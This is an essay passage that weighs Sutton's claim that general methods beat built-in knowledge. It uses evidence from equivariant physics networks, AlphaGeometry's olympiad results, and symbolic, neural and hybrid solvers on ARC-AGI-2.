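In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer and colleagues (2024) measured directly whether symmetry helps at scale. A network is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output by the same amount. For example, if a scene is rotated by 90 degrees, the force the network predicts also rotates by 90 degrees. The researchers trained equivariant and ordinary transformers to predict how solid objects move when they collide. The equivariant ones needed less data, although ordinary ones could close this gap by training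 for long enough on rotated copies of the examples. When both kinds used the same amount of compute, the equivariant transformers performed better at every amount tested.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found an even stronger effect in networks that predict the forces between atoms. The advantage of equivariant networks grew with more data and computation because their error fell faster than that of other networks. This is evidence against Sutton's advice about symmetries, at least for physical forces, which obey rotational symmetry exactly. However, these experiments used a tiny fraction of the computation used to train leading language models, and AlphaFold 3 shows that designers may reasonably drop even a true assumption if it complicates the system and the network can easily learn it from examples.

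### Olympiad geometry

AlphaGeometry (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a hybrid system that proves geometry theorems. A symbolic engine derives everything it can from the diagram. If that doesn't prove the theorem, a small language model adds a point or line, and the engine runs again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model might add the midpoint of the third side. The engine can then show that the two halves of the triangle match.

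The team tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Symbolic engine with hand-written rules for extra points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average human gold medallist | 25.9 |

Symbolic methods can do better than the results in this table. Sinha and colleagues (2024) combined a similar engine with Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, and solved 21 of the problems on a laptop without using a neural network. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry brought its total to 27.

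General language models then improved quickly. In July 2025, reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, including the geometry problem, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. A year earlier, DeepMind still needed a specialised geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, alongside AlphaProof. One geometry problem is a small sample, but solving it is a clear improvement over the earlier result of none out of 30.

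The hybrids were still faster. ByteDance reported that its geometry system, which also combines a language model with a symbolic engine, solved the 2025 problem in two seconds once it had a formal version of the problem. The engine also checks every step, whereas a proof in ordinary language needs a careful reader to check it.

### Grid puzzles

In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so it is hard to write the rules in advance or learn them from many examples.

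*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a 2026 system with no neural network. AlexNot looks for a short program that accounts for the examples it is given. "Fill every closed shape with yellow" is much shorter than a list of every cell that changes, so if both fit, AlexNot chooses the general rule. It searches by altering programs and keeping the better ones, with help from built-in detectors for basic patterns. People can read all of its reasoning.

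AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set at $0.000035 per puzzle, the cost of about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. That score would have beaten the leading general models in mid-2025. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, then listed Claude Opus 4 at 8.6% for $1.93 per puzzle, roughly 55,000 times the cost.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest. According to NVIDIA, NVARC's developers used large models to create practice puzzles beforehand, then trained small models that could adapt to each test puzzle from its examples.

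| System | Score | Test set | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public | $0.000035 |
| NVARC | 24.03% | Private | About $0.20 |
| AlexNot and NVARC | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | Semi-private | Not stated |

NVARC's figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra's from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores without costs. ARC Prize designed the puzzle sets to be similarly difficult, so the scores are roughly comparable. But developers can tune their systems to the public puzzles, so AlexNot's 13.33% is a little less impressive than the same score on hidden puzzles.

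The difference in test sets matters more for judging the combination, which scored 7.5 points higher than NVARC did on the private set. However, IntuitionLabs, citing NVIDIA, lists NVARC at 27.64%. If that is the leaderboard score, AlexNot added only about four points. Either way, AlexNot seems to solve some puzzles that NVARC misses, which is a good reason to combine them. Case and Danger themselves do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

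By November 2026, AlexNot was more than 80 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The best entries in that year's contest, which can run offline, were also far ahead of AlexNot. The winner scored 91.25% on the private set (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

Many of the strongest systems still use symbolic programs, but language models write them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write a program for each puzzle, test it on the examples and revise it. They scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for twelve hours, or up to 12 minutes of processor time for each of the 240 puzzles.

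Small neural networks have also become serious competitors among low-cost systems. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch that scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about half of AlexNot's score. Faisal reports that another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, higher than AlexNot and NVARC together. Structure alone does not guarantee a good result. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes a solver based on vector symbolic codes that scored 3.5% on the evaluation set of the easier ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.5%.

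### The limits of Sutton's claim

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods with more computation keep winning, but asks where this pattern ends. One possible limit is the supply of data. A Go program can generate millions of games by playing itself, but a hospital with 300 records of a rare disease can't produce more patients. In that case, a network with useful assumptions built in may stay ahead of a more general one, however cheap computing becomes.

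People can sometimes get around a shortage of data by turning their knowledge into examples. AlphaFold 3's developers rotated molecules, NVARC's team generated puzzles, and AlphaGeometry's team generated 100 million theorems and proofs. This blurs Sutton's distinction between knowledge that people build in and knowledge that a system discovers. The network has fewer built-in parts, but it has still learned something its designers already knew. The difference matters to anyone trying to interpret the network, because knowledge learned from examples has no labelled place in it.

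Low cost is a less secure advantage. AlexNot is ideal for solving a million easy puzzles on a very small budget, but neural systems keep getting cheaper for the same result. A symbolic system that is thousands of times cheaper today may be only a hundred times cheaper in a few years, and that difference may be too small to matter.

Structure can also help when inputs are unlike the training set. An exact rule still works outside the range of the training data, which is why DeepProbLog could sort much longer lists than those it had trained on. But the new inputs have to obey the same rule. In the balls-and-springs example, the network is efficient because it assumes that only balls joined by a spring affect each other. If two unconnected balls collide, the network will be wrong, because the graph has no link through which one could push the other.

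These cases limit Sutton's claim more than they refute it. He says that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so early wins for AlphaGeometry or AlphaFold 2 do not contradict him. General models have since caught up with or overtaken the specialists in two of the three fields. The equivariant networks fit his claim less well, because their advantage lasted or grew as far as anyone measured, which suggests that his advice is too broad. An assumption about what objects usually look like will probably become a handicap, but an exact law of physics may remain worth building in as long as the system only has to deal with physics.
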